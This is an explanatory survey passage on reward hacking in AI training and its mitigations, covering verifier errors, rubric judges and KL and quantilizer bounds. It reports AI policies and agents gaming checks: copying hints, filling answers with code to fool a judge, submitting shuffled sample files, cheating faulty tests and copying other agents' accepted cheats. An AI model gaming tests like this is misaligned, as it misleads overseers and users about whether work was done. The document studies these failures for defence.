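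Light tails were not enough to prevent the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the missing condition is independence between a reward model's errors and the quality of the answers, because the answers it overrates most may also tend to be bad. Limiting scores to a fixed range would deal with heavy tails but not with this dependence, and it can also distort the objective. If a share-trading program's reward can't fall below a set minimum, the program may receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

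### Editing the reward model

If the proxy becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data, developers can collect new data and retrain it. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If developers replace the reward model at equal intervals, dividing a run of total distance d into k stages, and the formula's coefficients a and b stay the same, the gold score rises by an extra b d ln k. With b = 0.25 and d = 10, four stages would add about 3.5 points. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

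Changing a reward model can unexpectedly affect the length of answers. In their forecasting study, Wang and colleagues made eight versions of a reward model, changing how much credit each gave for headings and bold text, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained six policies against each version and six against an unchanged control, for 54 runs in all. Policies trained against two versions that gave less credit for headings and more for summaries wrote extremely long answers. By the end of training, 48 per cent of answers under one version and 30 per cent under the other reached the length limit.

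The researchers could predict much of this kind of response without any training. They sampled answers from the current policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and checked which features went with a higher score under the new one. For the six versions without runaway growth in length, this analysis explained 82 per cent of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps.

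Predicting the effect on quality was harder. The same method ranked the edits almost correctly by how much they widened the gap between proxy and gold scores over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking had reversed. A developer who relies on a short trial could therefore choose the wrong edit, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that two standard repairs, penalizing length and combining reward models from different families, each led to lower quality than no audit at all, as rated by stronger judges. Frequent random audits with small fines raised quality, while rare random audits with large fines hardly changed it, even though the expected fine was the same.

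### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model fixed but change what they subtract from its score. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward.
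2. It can add one new penalty to a list, such as a penalty for asking several questions at once.
3. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers trigger it any more.

The researchers tested this on counselling and creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each task, with and without the penalties, and measured quality with separate benchmarks.

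| | Reward model only: best | Reward model only: final | Dynalize: best | Dynalize: final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Towards the end, the policies trained on the reward model alone had higher reward-model scores on both tasks but worse benchmark results. About 60 per cent of the counselling policy's replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect how often the policy does it.

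The habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of the creative-writing run, 59 per cent of its reasoning texts mentioned the online forum the prompts came from, up from 1 per cent.

Correcting a reward model's known mistakes once may not help much. In a further test, Baldo and colleagues paired answers that had triggered penalties with good answers to the same prompts, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the reward model's original 30,000 examples. A new policy trained against the corrected model still got worse at counselling as its score rose, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on its ordinary test set was 78.5 per cent before the correction and 78.6 per cent after, so it was no useful guide to the failure in either case. KataGo's developer also found that new failures appeared after training on positions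 from known attacks.

Dynalize can only penalise a habit that has already appeared. Replies starting with "Okay" spread as fast under Dynalize as in ordinary training until a penalty was added specifically for them. The most common habits never disappeared completely, and quality still fell slightly after its peak. The final Dynalize model beat the best checkpoint from ordinary training by only 0.11 points in counselling and 1.6 in creative writing. An ordinary run stopped at the right moment would therefore have come fairly close, but finding that moment requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

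The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other models rated the same counselling conversations, and the gaps were at least as large. The paper reports no such check for the stories, and no human ratings for either task.

### A reward model that trains alongside the policy

In video generation, a model can exploit a frozen reward model quickly. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score a video in the generator's compressed internal form, before it is turned into visible images. This saves computation, but it also gives training a direct route to whatever raises the score. With nothing to restrain the generator, the reward was close to its maximum after about 20 training steps, but the videos had begun to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

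Training on real videos at the same time slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of videos with clear movement fell from 68 to 28 per cent. By step 500, the reward model already scored generated videos higher than real ones.

The researchers then kept updating the reward model on the generator's latest videos, but this alone didn't solve the problem. The videos moved more at first, but later most of them were nearly still. Measures of consistency between frames improved because frames that don't change are perfectly consistent. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. A market maker that learns from its trades can likewise learn the wrong price from the people trading with it.

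CoRe adds two main restraints to the updating. The reward model trains on good and bad real videos as well as generated ones, so it can't succeed just by telling real from generated. CoRe updates it ten times for each update of the generator. The generator only has to match the score of a real video made for the same prompt. The reward stops influencing the generator once it does, which happened on 44 per cent of steps. Another term in the training objective keeps the generator's videos similar to the real ones in the features that the reward model uses.

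| | Step | Videos with movement (%) | Image quality | Subject consistency | Average of six measures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original generator | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 81.38 |
| Updated reward model, no restraints | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 | 83.60 |
| Updated reward model, no restraints | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 | 73.42 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 | 84.05 |

CoRe avoided the collapse and raised the generator's total on the VBench benchmark from 83.96 to 84.92, slightly above the best competing method at 84.78. But the subjects in its videos changed more from frame to frame, and image quality was lower than before training. The paper's appendix lists two CoRe runs at the same step with image quality of only about 61. The unrestrained version had already reached an average of 83.60 before it collapsed, so the restraints added little to the best result and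 mainly prevented the later decline.

There is limited evidence that the two restraints, matching real videos and the similarity term, prevent reward hacking for long. After a shared preparatory phase, Su and colleagues trained a generator with 1.3 billion parameters for only 100 steps on each objective under study. In those steps, a version rewarded for reaching a fixed high score was already drifting towards still pictures, with movement in 57 per cent of its videos. A version that only had to match real videos, without the similarity term, kept movement in 69 per cent, about where it started. They have not shown whether a larger generator, trained for longer, would get around both restraints.

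## Automated checkers and model judges used as rewards

When a program can check an answer, developers often train on the program's result instead of a reward model's score. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The program, called a verifier, might run tests on code or compare an answer with an answer key. For tasks that no program can check, such as giving medical advice, developers may use a language model as the verifier.

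In a common training method, the policy writes several answers to each question and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight answers to a programming problem, one that solves it and one that only stores the outputs the tests expect. Training reinforces both equally. If the verifier accepts all eight answers, or none, the policy learns nothing from that question.

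### False acceptances and false rejections

Training against a verifier tends to make its false rejections rarer and its false acceptances more common. Suppose the answer key says 1/2 and the verifier wrongly rejects "0.5". If the policy sometimes writes 1/2, it soon learns to do so every time, and the error stops mattering. But when the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the reward leads the policy to produce more answers like it. A verifier that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand before training could be wrong about most of the answers it accepts by the end.

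This argument applies to errors that follow a pattern, because a policy cannot learn to exploit random ones. If a verifier misjudges a random 10 per cent of answers, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right answers. Raising the rate of false rejections narrows the gap between these averages as much as raising the rate of false acceptances by the same amount.

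Random false rejections may do more damage in practice than random false acceptances. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that added random errors to the marking of school maths problems, in which false rejections did more harm. False rejections are also serious when the verifier rejects every good answer the policy can find, since the policy then has none to learn from.

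Tests written by programmers fail systematically because they check only some inputs. Rajan, whose work Arunkumar and colleagues also cite, reports that 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs, have tests that accept an incorrect fix.

### When wrong answers crowd out right ones

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the condition under which wrong answers take over. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. They treat training as a smooth increase in the verifier's acceptance rate, without sampling noise.

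Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. Let c, h and r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, in other words the changes to the network that would raise each of them fastest. The share q grows exactly when

(h − c) · (c − r) + q |h − c|² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, learning the required answer format might help hacks more than it helps correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself.

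For a policy that chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate parameter for each, the condition reduces to 2q − 1 > 0. The hack's share of accepted answers therefore grows only if it is already more than half. The threshold can be lower when answers share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the hacked share grew from an initial 30 per cent.

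Correct answers can become more common even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers, because total acceptance is rising too. If acceptance rises from 50 to 80 per cent while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 20 to 40 per cent, correct answers still rise from 40 to 48 per cent of all answers. In the simulation that started with a 10 per cent hacked share, correctness kept rising. It rose at first and then fell when the share started at 30 per cent, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50 per cent.

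Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits using a table, producing a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each question came with a hint in which the last pair was right and the earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint passed the check.

Before reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 69.5 per cent of the model's answers to test questions, and 30.5 per cent of all answers were correct. After 20 rounds of training on a total of 320 answers, it accepted 99.4 per cent, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. These are averages over five runs, and in each run acceptance rose and accuracy fell.

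The researchers had already shown the model examples of copying the hint, so it did not have to discover the exploit. Hacks made up 56 per cent of its accepted answers at the start. The experiment shows how quickly training can amplify an exploit that a policy already uses, but not how often a policy would find one without being shown examples.

### Auditing accepted answers

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can be guaranteed to detect hacking from training records if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. If a verifier gives identical verdicts in two tasks, the training records will be identical too, even if every accepted answer is right in one task and some are wrong in the other. For the same reason, a KL penalty can't guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers.

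The proof allows any pattern of right and wrong among the accepted answers. A person who reads the records and notices the model copying its hints is using outside knowledge about what a correct answer looks like, which the proof excludes.

Audits can supply such knowledge systematically. Moya and colleagues checked a random sample of accepted answers and adjusted each training update to make the kinds of hack they found less likely. The model ended up 97.2 per cent correct when they audited every accepted answer (about 293 per run) and 95.2 per cent correct when they audited a quarter (about 72 per run). These audits were easy and always right because a program could work out the true answer. An audit of a medical answer may need a doctor, who may also be wrong.

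### Seven kinds of faulty verifier

Arunkumar and colleagues compared different verifier faults on a task where they could compute the true quality of every answer. In the task, a set of rules decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, based on ten features such as the tool it requests and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features each decision depends on. The model being trained had to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. Its true score, at most 1, combined precision (how many of the cited features mattered) with recall (how many of the necessary features it cited).

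The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against an exact verifier, and against faulty verifiers of seven kinds. The model scored 0.731 before training. The table gives its true score afterwards on rule sets not used in training, with two figures where the researchers ran the training twice.

| Verifier | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---:|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
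| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
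| Out of date | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Cannot tell certain features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Model judge | A language model decides which features the answer cites | 0.865 |

The policies exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by adding unnecessary features to their explanations. One explanation cited eight features when only three determined the outcome. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true score of about 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier did not penalize the extra features. At the end of one run, this verifier's average score was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

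The outcome-only verifier caused a different problem because it soon gave every answer full marks for having the right decision. This left the policy with nothing to learn from on 137 of the 150 steps. Its explanations gradually became slightly worse than they were originally.

The out-of-date and coarse verifiers did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually scored the better of two explanations higher, and this training method depends mainly on how answers to the same question compare. The model judge, a version of Claude Haiku, also ranked explanations well, though its result comes from a single run.

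Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that score too generously do more damage than those that score too harshly. They measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, and multiplied this by the share of training steps in which the policy learned anything. When this product was equal, the policy lost 2.3 times as much true quality with generous verifiers as with harsh ones.

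That comparison is per unit of error. In total, noise at 15 per cent did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, and it counts as harsh because it lowered scores on average. But 15 per cent is a lot of noise, because with ten features, a 15 per cent chance of misreading each one affects about 80 per cent of explanations.

When the researchers repeated the work with different software and hardware, generous verifiers again did more damage per unit of error, but the size of the damage changed. The sufficiency verifier had caused an average loss of 0.218 points in the original runs. In ten new runs, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096 points, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

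### Model judges that mark against a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often give a model judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions the main side effects". The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but was not used in training.

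Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the judge's newly credited criteria got no credit from any of the three panel members.

| Judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% |
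| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten. By the end, the whole panel judged nearly two-thirds of its new credits wrong. The two figures have different denominators, but the judge's record on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how it would grade answers trained against it, just as KataGo's record against ordinary opponents had been a poor guide to its play against adversaries. The stronger judge made far fewer such mistakes, and its error rate did not rise over time.

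A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, gave similar results. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of judge and subject, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

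The judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, the criterion had two parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. For example, an answer might get credit for "advises stopping the drug and seeing a doctor" when it only advised stopping the drug. In other cases, the judge gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or for an answer that covered the right general topic but left out the specific point.

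Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without a panel of stronger judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When this gap stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had usually stopped improving. The two turning points were within 100 training steps of each other in all four runs.

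A better judge could not correct a poor rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions, but when judging overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

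The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than to list all the ways it could go wrong. The study didn't test this explanation by changing the weights.

### Code that overwhelmed a judge

Even when a model judge makes only part of the decision, a policy may learn to exploit that part. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, such as finding out which city most of the user's friends live in. When an action changes something on the phone, the verifier compares that action with a reference solution. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text, such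 as a message, means the same as the reference.

In search tasks, the verifier checks only the agent's final message to the user. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code. In one example, the agent had to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The agent said it had found the answer, but it then wrote long, tangled template code for counting events instead of giving a name, and the verifier accepted the message.

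Froger and colleagues added another language model check, independent of the task, on whether the message was written in a suitable style. In follow-up training, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. They don't report how often the exploit occurred or how much time the policy had to find a way around the new check.

They also tested the verifier on 450 hand-marked attempts. When the final verifier accepted an attempt, it was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a language model that judged whole attempts by itself using the same criteria. Splitting the decision into small checks, many of them exact, removed most of the false acceptances.

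In *Gaia2* the policy fooled the judge, but a policy can also settle for a poor answer that a correct verifier accepts as valid. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training models to write machine-learning programs for Kaggle-style tasks. Each task includes a sample submission file that shows the required format. On difficult tasks, some models, particularly smaller ones in early experiments, randomly shuffled this file and submitted it as their solution.

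Rewards soon levelled off at a very low value. A shuffled file presumably scores badly but still beats a program that crashes and submits nothing, so a model that rarely completes the real task may get more reward from shuffling than from trying. The developers had another model, o3-mini, read each program before it ran. If o3-mini detected cheating, the program did not run and received a reward of −0.5. Cheating therefore gets a lower reward than failing honestly, as long as the model being trained doesn't learn to fool o3-mini as well.

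### Frontier models and faulty tests

Developers can measure how often a finished model cheats by giving it tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so that any apparent success counts as cheating. The figures below show the share of cases in which each model cheated. They come from *Section 4a* and *Reward Hacking*, two pages of an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

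| | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every condition. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to cheat than it did without the instruction. Anthropic has since replaced both models. Most real tasks are possible, so these figures overstate how often the models would cheat in everyday work.

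Models can also get credit on solvable tasks without solving them. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. In 63 per cent of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 at its Max setting had retrieved the existing fix, for example from the project's history or the web, instead of working one out. Scores fell sharply when Cursor blocked these sources.

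The tests in such a case may be working correctly, because the retrieved fix does repair the bug. If a user only wants working software, looking up a known fix may be sensible. The score is misleading only as a measure of whether the model can fix a bug that nobody has fixed before.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A false acceptance can also affect agents that are not in training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, and they could report the fault instead.

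Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of one another's earlier work, which labelled each piece of code as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 cheated.

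An accepted cheat may encourage other agents to cheat because it seems to give permission, or because it shows them how to pass the test. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the acceptance label mattered, but copying was still very common. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record then cheated.

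A better verifier can catch a cheat and withhold the reward, but an agent that can still read the rejected code may copy it. Removing the code from the record might therefore work better than labelling it as rejected, although Vaid did not test this.

Warnings from other agents helped more, if they came before the cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater's work. That number fell to 12 with one warning in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two warnings. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

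Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its behaviour may depend on the set-up, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

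None of these agents changed through training. They picked up the habit of cheating from what they read, and they cheated less when they lost access to that material. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and were still in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

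## Which market limits could carry over to AI training

Before anyone trades, the owner of a prediction market that runs on Hanson's formula knows the most they could lose. Developers who train a policy against a reward model or a verifier would like a similar figure for how far training can mislead them. Markets have three protections that developers could copy: a cap on total loss, a limit on how strongly the counterparty responds, and a pricing rule that makes cycles of trades unprofitable.

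### A cap on optimisation

The Intrade exploit ended when the program's credit ran out, because a trader's profit comes out of someone else's account. A reward model has no such limit on the high scores it can produce, and capping the total reward would stop honest training as soon as it stopped cheating. Developers therefore have to limit the optimisation instead. They can restrict how far the policy moves from its starting point, how many answers it chooses from, or how many times it queries the evaluator.

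A cap on KL divergence comes with a guarantee, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* derives from a standard inequality. Take the evaluator's error to be its score minus the true quality, measured on the same scale, and suppose that this error always lies in a range of width B. If the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is K, then

change in average error ≤ B √(K/2)

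With B = 1 and K = 0.08, the limit is √0.04, or 0.2. Training can then add at most 0.2 to the average overestimate, no matter how long it runs or which exploit the model learns.

To prove this, suppose training moves a share v of the policy's probability from some answers to others. The average error can then change by at most v times B, and v is at most √(K/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

Some policies come very close to this limit. Suppose the evaluator scores some answers 1 point too high and all others correctly. If a policy goes from giving overrated answers 40 per cent of the time to 60 per cent, the KL divergence is about 0.08 and the average error rises by 0.2. The increase is smaller when overrated answers are rarer to begin with. If they start at 1 per cent, the same KL divergence allows them to reach only about 7 per cent.

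The guarantee holds only if B covers every answer that training might find, including answers nobody has seen. A developer can't establish that by checking a sample, and if errors are heavy-tailed, there may be no useful B. If scores and quality both run from 0 to 1, errors can run from −1 to 1, so the only safe value of B may be 2.

The guarantee also requires a cap on how much the model's behaviour changes. Developers who improve a system by rewriting its prompt sometimes limit the number of edits instead. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that one new line can greatly change a model's behaviour, so an edit limit doesn't supply a value for K.

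Finally, the bound covers only the error that training adds. In an example from the same paper with five possible outputs, the starting policy gives a worthless output half the time, and the proxy scores that output 0.90. A policy that gives this output more often raises its proxy reward from 0.75 to 0.87, while its true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.44 nats. A small change was enough because the error was present before training.

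The bound can prove that training improved true quality only when the range of errors is narrower than the range of scores. The proof subtracts the most the average error could have grown from the rise in the average proxy score, but the same inequality limits both. If scores and errors each have a range of 1 and K is 0.08, neither average can rise by more than 0.2, so growth in error could explain any possible rise in the score. If errors are confined to a range of 0.2, their average can grow by at most 0.04, and any larger rise in the score would include some improvement in true quality.

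The bound also stops being informative early. With B = 1, it allows a shift of 0.31 for the best of two answers and 0.84 for the best of ten. From 20 answers on, it allows more than 1, which adds nothing to knowing B. In the worked example based on the formula from Gao and colleagues, quality didn't peak until 147 answers. The bound applies to the average answer, whereas a market maker's cap covers all its trades together. A policy that answers a million questions could collect 200,000 undeserved points within an average limit of 0.2 per answer.

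*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) offers a guarantee that uses the typical error instead of the worst one. It considers a cheap reward model, the surrogate, that developers fit to a limited number of expensive evaluations. The shortfall from training on the surrogate instead of the expensive reward is at most

(λ/2) × (largest probability ratio) × (variance of the surrogate's error)

Here λ is the strength of optimisation, and the variance is measured on the answers the developers paid to evaluate. The ratio compares how often the optimised policies give an answer with how often it appeared among the evaluated ones. With λ = 1 and a variance of 0.01, a ratio of 10 limits the shortfall to 0.05, but a ratio of 1,000 limits it only to 5. Developers who can run only a few expensive evaluations should therefore use them on the kinds of answers that training is likely to produce.

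### Quantilizers

A KL cap still lets a policy make one disastrous answer far more common if the rest of its behaviour changes little. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead limits how much more common each answer can become. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a program whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

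A quantilizer needs a trusted policy, such as an imitation of careful people, and a fraction q. It ranks the trusted policy's possible answers by proxy score, discards all but the top fraction q, and chooses one of the remaining answers in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1 per cent, a developer could sample 1,000 answers from the trusted policy and pick one at random from the ten with the highest proxy scores.

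A quantilizer with fraction q makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Expected harm, on any measure that is never negative, is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under that policy, even if the developer has no idea what the harm is. If the trusted policy does something catastrophic once in a million times, a 1 per cent quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000 times. Another policy with the same KL divergence from the trusted policy, 4.6 nats, could do it about 38 per cent of the time.

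Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since picking the best of 100 answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. But the quantilizer gets a higher proxy score under the same limit. Its answers rank on average at the 99.5th percentile of the trusted policy's answers, while the best of 100 averages about the 99th.

The limit weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent takes two steps and picks each from the top eighth of its options, a harmful combination of steps can become 64 times as likely. Choosing from the top eighth of whole plans would keep the limit at 8, but the agent would have to generate and compare those plans.

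The guarantee also depends on the trusted policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. If the goal is for a machine to do something no person has done, there are no examples of people doing it well to start from.

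Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee applies. It holds however much the proxy overstates true performance, as long as the demonstrations are adequate on average, but only if the amount by which the proxy understates performance is limited. If neither error is limited, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

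Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. A car had to climb a hill but earned reward for being further to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, which a player could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and did worse than the quantilizers. A 1 per cent quantilizer did clearly better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

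These quantilizers were small networks that imitated the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the proof. The results support using a quantilizer instead of full optimisation, but they give little reason to prefer a quantilizer over simply copying good examples.

### What restraint costs

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how much an agent can optimise when it acts is unlikely to be worthwhile. Such limits assume that hacks take more optimisation to find than the intended behaviour does, but they restrict useful planning and execution as well as hacks. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues, whose agents received approval for each step and no reward for later outcomes. This prevented hacks that need several steps to produce a reward.

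*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows this drawback in a test of how a robot selects among possible actions. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. It then considered 75 candidates and chose among them at random, with better odds for higher scores. The better settings raised safe completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared when the candidates had nearly equal odds.

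Developers therefore have to find the right amount of restraint by testing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection on a proxy gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a developer with an independent measure of quality can search for the peak efficiently.

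### Bounded rewards

In Hanson's market with b = 100, one share can move the price by at most a quarter of a cent. The equivalent rule in training limits how much more reward the policy can get for a change in its answer. The simplest version sets a maximum reward.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They subtract the score of a reference answer from the score of the policy's answer and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. One that scores a point higher earns 0.73, and one that scores three points higher earns 0.95, so raising the score further can add less than 0.05.

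They compared this with other treatments of the same reward model, training a 2-billion-parameter model for one pass through the data. They then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
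| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to lie between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus the reference score | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, and answers under it grew to more than three times their original length. This was probably because the window followed the running average, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores and the policy could always gain more. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum makes each extra point worth less as the range widens. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced hacking.

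The shape of the curve also affects learning. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid shifted to the right, so that it was nearly flat where training began, with a slope almost 700 times smaller than the recommended version's. The policy improved slowly at first, then hacked the reward when it reached the steep part.

The sigmoid's benefit may come partly from more stable training. Fu and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that relies on a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Very large rewards are hard to predict and can destabilise the critic. When they used GRPO, which compares answers within a group and has no critic, the sigmoid helped less. A sigmoid also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so if the reward model scores nonsense highest, nonsense still gets the highest reward.

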